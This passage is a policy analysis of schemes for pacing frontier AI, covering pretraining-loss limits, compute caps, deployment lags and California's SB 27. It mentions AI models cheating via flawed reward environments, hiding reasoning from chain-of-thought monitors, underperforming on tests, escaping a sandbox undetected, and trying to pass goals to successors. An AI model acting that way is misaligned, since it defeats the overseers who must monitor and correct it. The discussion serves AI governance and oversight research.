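Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous. Under a limit on loss, developers might train smaller base models and then apply far more reinforcement learning to them. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat if the scoring system is faulty. Anthropic has thousands of training environments, each a set of tasks with a scoring system, and says flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

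The incentive is real, though a cynic might reply that Anthropic would say this of any rule that favored a rival's strengths. Pretraining may still be the right thing to limit. Pachocki warned that existing methods of auditing models would keep getting worse, and pointed to OpenAI's finding that models with lower pretraining loss can do more reasoning without writing it down. If the goal is to keep models that current methods can monitor, loss may be a better proxy than a capability index would suggest, because it tracks one of the things that make monitoring fail. But a limit on loss would not cover the ways reinforcement learning can weaken monitoring.

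### Kaplan's set of measures

Kaplan would keep tracking loss and add three measures: the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He says the aim is to avoid AI systems building better AI systems (recursive self-improvement) without human oversight.

| Measure | What staying within a limit would show | What could still go wrong |
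|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | The base model predicts the test text no better than a set level | Later training adds dangerous abilities |
| Capability after all training | The finished model scores below a set level on chosen tests | The tests omit an ability, or the model underperforms on purpose |
| Ability to evade monitoring | A particular monitor caught enough of the model's attempts | The model finds a method the testers didn't try |
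| Speedup of AI research | AI is not accelerating research beyond a set rate | The estimate is too uncertain to compare with the limit |

The last measure is the closest to Kaplan's goal and the hardest to use. METR's published estimates for Anthropic ran from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. If the limit were 2, nobody could tell from those estimates whether Anthropic had crossed it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates the share of the company's research that AI leads, but it relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models. A rise in that share would be a useful warning, but a limit on it would be hard to enforce until outsiders had checked the ratings against human judgment.

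Measuring capability after training answers the first objection most directly, since it would rank o3 above GPT-4.5. But it brings back the problems that led Pachocki to prefer loss. Somebody has to choose the benchmarks, replace them when models master them, and decide how to combine them. A developer that uses its own index can influence each of these choices.

Tests of evasion measure something that matters directly to anyone relying on monitoring. Several measures together would also be harder to game than loss alone, if a developer had to stay within a limit on each measure and not just on their average.

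Someone also has to check models the public never sees. 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic's loss curve includes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and that the last is much more capable than the company's best public model. Kaplan suggests that embedded evaluators verify the figures for such models. This clearly improves on OpenAI's essays, but the evaluators would still depend on the access each company chose to give them.

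### When could a developer pass the limit?

Pachocki's proposal has two verification targets, the limit itself and the milestone that developers must reach before they may cross it. He hasn't chosen a number for the limit, but once the companies agree on a test text, they can measure loss to two decimal places. He defines the milestone much less precisely, giving only an example, "the development of a successor to CoT monitors", meaning a replacement for the systems that read a model's chain of thought.

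A company could meet the literal wording of that condition by developing a new monitor that doesn't work. A usable milestone would specify what the monitor has to achieve. For example, it might have to catch 95 percent of planted sabotage while raising false alarms on fewer than 1 percent of ordinary tasks, with outside testers planting the sabotage and counting the results.

Mistakes about the milestone would also do more harm. A slight error in measuring loss makes a company stop a little early or a little late, but if a verifier wrongly decides that the new monitor works, every company that accepts the finding may go on to train models that nobody can oversee.

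Testers can also try a monitor only on models that exist. Suppose the limit is 0.70 and a monitor does well on models just above it. The companies want permission to build a model at 0.65, which may be better at hiding what it is doing. When Claude Mythos 5.2 tried to escape AISI's weakest sandbox, it succeeded undetected far more often than earlier models had, so a monitor that works on one generation may not work on the next. Smaller steps would help. If each new limit were only 0.02 below the last, testers could repeat the tests on the first model past it before anyone used that model. But at the rate METR measured for 2026, OpenAI would reach a new limit about every seven weeks.

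In a comment on Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone knows, or will soon know, how to get strong evidence that it is safe to continue. If he is right, an honest verifier would never let developers past the first limit. Companies that had spent billions of dollars waiting would then have a strong motive to accept a weaker milestone, and a vague milestone would make this easy.

Defenders of the proposal can fairly call it a first step. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who analyzed the figures, called perplexity a natural metric to build limits around in many possible pacing schemes. OpenAI gave up some commercial secrecy to publish its models' losses, and Anthropic followed within two weeks. Outsiders could learn something from the data without either company agreeing on a limit. But before anyone treats a pass as permission to train a more powerful model, the companies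 should put at least as much work into defining the milestone as they have into the loss curve.

Stein-Perlman's broader objection would apply even if both targets were perfect. While a limit held, researchers could keep finding better algorithms without training any model that crossed it. When the limit ended, or if someone stole the research, all that progress could go into a new model at once. He would rather slow the research itself, preferably by capping the computing power developers can use.

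## Should a scheme verify how developers use their computing power?

Larsen and Dean (2026) proposed a cap of this kind in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a few days before Pachocki's essay. They write for the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress. Under their plan, AI companies would regularly disclose how they divide their compute among research, customers and other uses, and independent auditors would verify the figures. Companies would then limit the share they use for capabilities R&D, meaning research, experiments and training that make AI models more capable.

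Their example shows a company's compute before and after the change:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Customer work that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Filters that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| R&D with little effect on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle chips | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows add up to the capabilities share, which falls from 66 to 20 percent. Most of the freed chips go to serving customers, so the company keeps earning money from them. The cap also covers work that a limit on pretraining loss would not cover, including reinforcement learning and the small experiments that lead to better algorithms.

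### Producing the figure

A company would arrive at its disclosure in five steps:

1. It logs every job on its chips, including who started the job, how long it ran, and which chips and data it used.
2. It converts the time on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100.
3. It sorts the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, using both AI and human reviewers, and estimates how many chips were idle.
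4. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, an estimated error rate and short descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it didn't count as capabilities work.
5. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

The conversion in step 2 involves a choice that affects the result. Suppose a company has equal numbers of old and new chips and does all its capabilities research on the old ones. If it counts a new chip as two old ones, research accounts for 33 percent of its computing power. If it counts a new chip as four old ones, the share is 20 percent. Both ratios might be defensible, because a new chip can be four times as fast at one job and twice as fast at another. Larsen and Dean propose that companies publish their ratios, but a cap would be fairer if every company had to use the same ratios.

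To discourage false reports, Larsen and Dean suggest that companies put the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later in their financial statements. They expect chief executives and boards to check the numbers more carefully if they could be liable for errors.

Even so, they don't think these basic steps would withstand the pressure of a real slowdown. They argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. How good that is depends on what the 6 percent is a percentage of. If it means 6 percent of a company's total compute, a company that reports 15 percent could be using 21 percent, 40 percent more than a 15 percent cap allows. If it means 6 percent of the reported figure, the true share would be at most about 16 percent. A company that publishes an error rate should therefore state which it means.

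### How much would a 15 percent cap slow AI?

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. They use the term to mean a surge in progress once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. They are not very confident in any detail of the plan and think a year would most likely be too short to prevent AI from taking over. They want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable.

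Any such estimate depends on when the surge would otherwise come. The AI Futures Project's median forecast for AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is July 2027. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) uses a similar model but assumes that AI would be slower to learn to judge whether a gain on a test has real-world value. It puts the same milestone in February 2029. On that forecast, a cap starting in January 2027 would have about two years to slow research before the surge, instead of six months.

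The estimate also depends on how much research needs large amounts of compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) describes a model in which halving the growth in compute halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. But the model assumes that AI can't produce a surge through better software alone, and such a surge is much of what Larsen and Dean fear.

Past innovations give some reason to doubt that a cap would slow research much. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 pretraining improvements used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The compute needed to develop the more demanding ones doubled each year, but Barnett concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But researchers usually try many ideas that fail for each one that works,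 and a cap would reduce the number they could try.

A cap on the share of compute used for capabilities work also allows more of that work as companies buy more chips. Cutting capabilities work from 66 to 15 percent of a company's compute reduces it by a factor of 4.4. If the company's total compute then grew by 180 percent a year, the growth rate in ronbodkin's model, its capabilities compute would return to the original amount in about 17 months. That would still be far less than it would have had without the cap, but regulators would need to lower the percentage over time to keep the amount from growing.

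### What counts as capabilities research?

An auditor can measure how long a job ran, but someone has to decide whether the job was capabilities research. Larsen and Dean would count any compute that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, as capabilities research. They admit that the category is hard to define crisply and has many edge cases.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set three requirements for a definition:

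- Substantially restricting the compute spent on these activities should substantially slow AI progress.
- This should remain true if companies adjust or redescribe their work to avoid the label.
- The definition should be fairly simple, so that reasonable experts mostly agree on how to classify a given activity.

The simplest definition that meets all three counts everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield reject it because they want companies to be able to spend the rest of their compute on safety, and because they think giving outsiders access to models spreads power and information about what the models can do. They would therefore exclude some narrow safety work and narrow product development, but suggest dropping one or both exclusions if they prove too hard to judge.

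A few hypothetical cases show why they might:

- **Cheaper models:** A product team halves the cost of running a model. Customers benefit, but the company can also run twice as many AI research agents on the same chips.
- **Safety tests:** A safety team builds 10,000 programming tasks to find out whether a model cheats. Another team could later use the same tasks to train a better programmer.
- **Customer conversations:** Answering a customer's question isn't research, but the company may later train a model on the conversation.

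Under Larsen and Dean's definition, the first project would count as capabilities work, and the second probably would too. The definition includes customer work only if it feeds back into training.

Westover and Sheffield would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI. This is the right preference for slowing AI down, because companies will search the exclusions for loopholes. But a company that has to fit both a safety project and a more profitable capabilities project under the same 15 percent limit may well drop the safety project.

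#### Meeting the cap by changing labels

Suppose the company in Larsen and Dean's example has to limit capabilities research to 15 percent of its compute, and the rule doesn't count product development or safety research toward the cap. The company moves 30 percent of its compute from capabilities research to customers. It still needs to cut another 21 points, so it relabels work on faster models as product development and work on harder training tasks as safety evaluation.

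| Use of compute | Before the cap | After, as reported | After, by effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities work | 66% | 15% | 36% |
| Product development and safety research | 4% | 25% | 4% |
| Everything else | 30% | 60% | 60% |

The logs are accurate, the company hasn't hidden any chips, and an auditor who applies a loose definition would pass it. But capabilities compute has fallen by only 45 percent, not the 77 percent that the report implies. If the speed of research rises with the square root of compute (a simplifying assumption), research continues at 74 percent of its old pace, compared with 48 percent if the company had met the cap.

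The 30 published project descriptions would help. Larsen and Dean would choose them in proportion to compute, so about 25 would come from the renamed projects, and outside experts could object. But to uphold the objection, a regulator would need a definition that clearly rules those projects out.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a rule that would avoid much of this argument. Companies would have to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety research and publish nearly all the resulting code and outputs. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors. An auditor would mainly have to check whether the company had published the work, which is easier than judging its purpose.

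However, a company might keep its best methods out of safety experiments to avoid publishing them, which would make the experiments less relevant to its real models. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting with a minimum of about 5 percent and raising it to perhaps 25 percent if the research proves useful. When it modeled a rule that left 5 percent of compute for capabilities, it still assumed that the published safety work would improve capabilities as much as another 5 percent would.

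### Delaying the use of new models

Another way to slow AI research is to restrict which models can help with it. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean (elifland and romeo, 2026) compare a compute cap with a "deployment lag", which would let companies use a model for AI research only once it is a set number of months old. A related rule, a "freeze", would bar the use of any model above a fixed capability level.

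A lag has little effect while AI contributes little to research, but a much larger effect once AI does most of it. If AI's contribution to the speed of research doubles every year, a company limited to models nine months old would at first lose about 40 percent of that contribution. If it doubles every three months, the company would lose almost 90 percent.

People who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development might therefore accept a lag, since they would expect to lose little from it. A lag would also let the public use new models before the developer used them for research, giving outsiders a chance to notice problems first. And it would delay the opportunity for a model capable of sabotaging AI research to do so.

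A fixed cap would slow research as soon as it took effect, but most of the extra time would come while models were still relatively weak. The AI Futures Project thinks that time would be more useful later, when the risks are higher and more capable AI could help more with safety research.

| | Cap on capabilities R&D | Lag on new models |
|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | The share of compute for capabilities research | The age of the models that help with research |
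| When it slows progress most | From the start | Once AI does much of the research |
| What auditors must judge | Whether each large job improves capabilities | Whether a new model helped with AI research |
| What else they must know | What all the company's chips are doing | What all the company's chips are doing |

Both rules need a full account of compute because a company could otherwise comply on the chips auditors see and do the prohibited work elsewhere. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every plan for slowing AI, except shutting down the chips, needs such an account. To verify a lag, auditors would also have to separate internal from external use and make sure customers weren't doing research with the new model and passing the results back to the developer.

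A lag also requires a definition of AI research. If an engineer asks a new model to fix a bug in a program that the company uses both to serve customers and to run experiments, someone has to decide whether that counts as AI research.

Lifland and Dean think caps are about as good as lags, or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. If one turned out to be much easier to pass into law, they would support that one.

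### California's SB 27

A California bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act (SB 27), would combine them. State Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta presented it on December 7, 2026, according to White in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. It is only a proposal, and the legislature's session doesn't begin in earnest until January 4.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors. They describe two restrictions that would start on April 1, 2027:

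- **Cap:** A very large developer could spend no more than a set percentage of its compute on frontier AI research. The rule would cover developers that had spent over $1 billion on such research in the past year and had trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP.
- **Lag:** For a set period after last changing a frontier model, the developer could train it further, test it, sell access to it, or use it for safety and security, but not use it for frontier AI research.

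The bill doesn't yet specify the percentage or the length of the lag, and those two numbers will largely determine how much it slows AI. From July 2027, the state's emergency services office could also limit the rate of progress in other ways or set a minimum share of compute for safety.

The 10^25 threshold could defeat much of the bill's purpose. Lifland and colleagues think a new model trained with slightly less compute than this can probably already beat the older, larger models that a lag of several months would allow. A developer could therefore use the new model for its research and still comply. Like any fixed compute threshold, this one would also weaken as algorithms improved. They recommend removing or revising the exemption for models below the threshold.

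Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* describes a bill that would require developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute. But independent verification of those reports wouldn't become compulsory until October 2028, 18 months after the bill's cap began, and the regulator couldn't audit the companies itself before then. All of the bill's analysts who gave forecasts expect AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027. If they are right, nobody would be required to verify the cap when it mattered most.

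The bill also counts operations and lets each developer choose how to measure them. A developer could therefore lower its reported share without changing its research, as the example of old and new chips showed. The state could fix this by adopting a single conversion table.

Reactions to the bill show some of the same doubts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, wouldn't have supported a bill like it a year ago but endorses this one because the situation is urgent. He reports that Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, has mixed feelings because of the cap on the fraction of compute.

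### Measuring AI-led research and oversight

Both rules limit the inputs to AI research. A scheme could instead try to measure how much of the research is done by AI and whether people can control it. In September 2026 Anthropic published three measures of this kind: how much of its AI R&D is led by AI, how well people can oversee its AI agents and intervene in what they do, and how it allocates compute.

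Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI R&D in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Campbell (2026) reported the 26 percent figure in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. That share is more relevant than a share of compute to concerns about AI improving itself, but it doesn't show how much faster the research is going. If people did as much work as before and all of Claude's work was extra, total research would be 35 percent higher (1/0.74 ≈ 1.35). If Claude only replaced work that people used to do, the total would be unchanged.

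The share is also open to interpretation. If an engineer chooses the question, Claude designs and runs the experiment, and the engineer decides what to do next, two competent reviewers could disagree about who led the project. A company facing a limit on the share would have a reason to say the engineer led it.

A rule on oversight may come even closer to the goal. A company could meet both the cap and the lag, by keeping its capabilities research to 15 percent of its compute and using only old models, and still let those models run experiments unsupervised. An oversight rule could forbid this, but a verifier would have to test whether the oversight works, not just confirm that it exists.

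Compute allocation is the easiest of the three to verify, and Anthropic's decision to publish it is a useful start on the disclosures that Larsen and Dean propose. Anthropic plans to have embedded evaluators monitor measures like these, which would be a good way to find out how often outsiders agree with the company's classifications before a law depends on them.

### Should careful companies face the same cap?

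A serious objection to limits on inputs is that they bind careful and careless developers alike. Suppose one company closely monitors its research agents and uses a safer training method that takes twice as much compute, while its competitor does neither. Under a 15 percent cap, the careful company can do only half as many training runs of a given size as its competitor, so the cap gives it a reason to drop the safer method.

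A limit on risk would reward careful companies. Under the AI Futures Project's preferred long-term rule, outside assessors would estimate each company's risk, and the company would have to keep that risk below a threshold, such as a 1 percent chance of an existential catastrophe per month. If a company caught a model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor, this limit would encourage the company to stop using the model until it had fixed the problem, whereas a compute cap would only slow the company down.

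But the assessors might be wrong, and companies would pressure them to report low numbers. A hostile government could also use a subjective estimate to punish a company it disliked. The AI Futures Project argues that a compute rule is harder to abuse because it applies to all frontier companies equally. A regulator can also enforce it before anyone knows how to distinguish a 1 percent monthly risk from a 3 percent one.

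In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) agrees that limits on inputs are easy to measure and agree to, but warns that they seem fairly easy to game. He would combine them in sequence with safety standards that developers must meet before going further and limits on how much progress developers may make at a time.

Lifland points out that safety standards need compute verification too. If a company fails to meet a standard, the regulator has to be able to stop its training runs and know that the company isn't continuing them on other chips. So it makes sense to build the accounting system first, even for people who would prefer to regulate risk directly.

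A regulator could then reward careful companies. For example, every company might start with a cap of 15 percent, and one whose monitor caught at least 95 percent of the sabotage planted by outside testers might be allowed 20 percent. This would reduce the disadvantage of using safer methods. But if the sabotage test were too easy, careless companies would also qualify, and all of them could do a third more capabilities research than under the flat cap.
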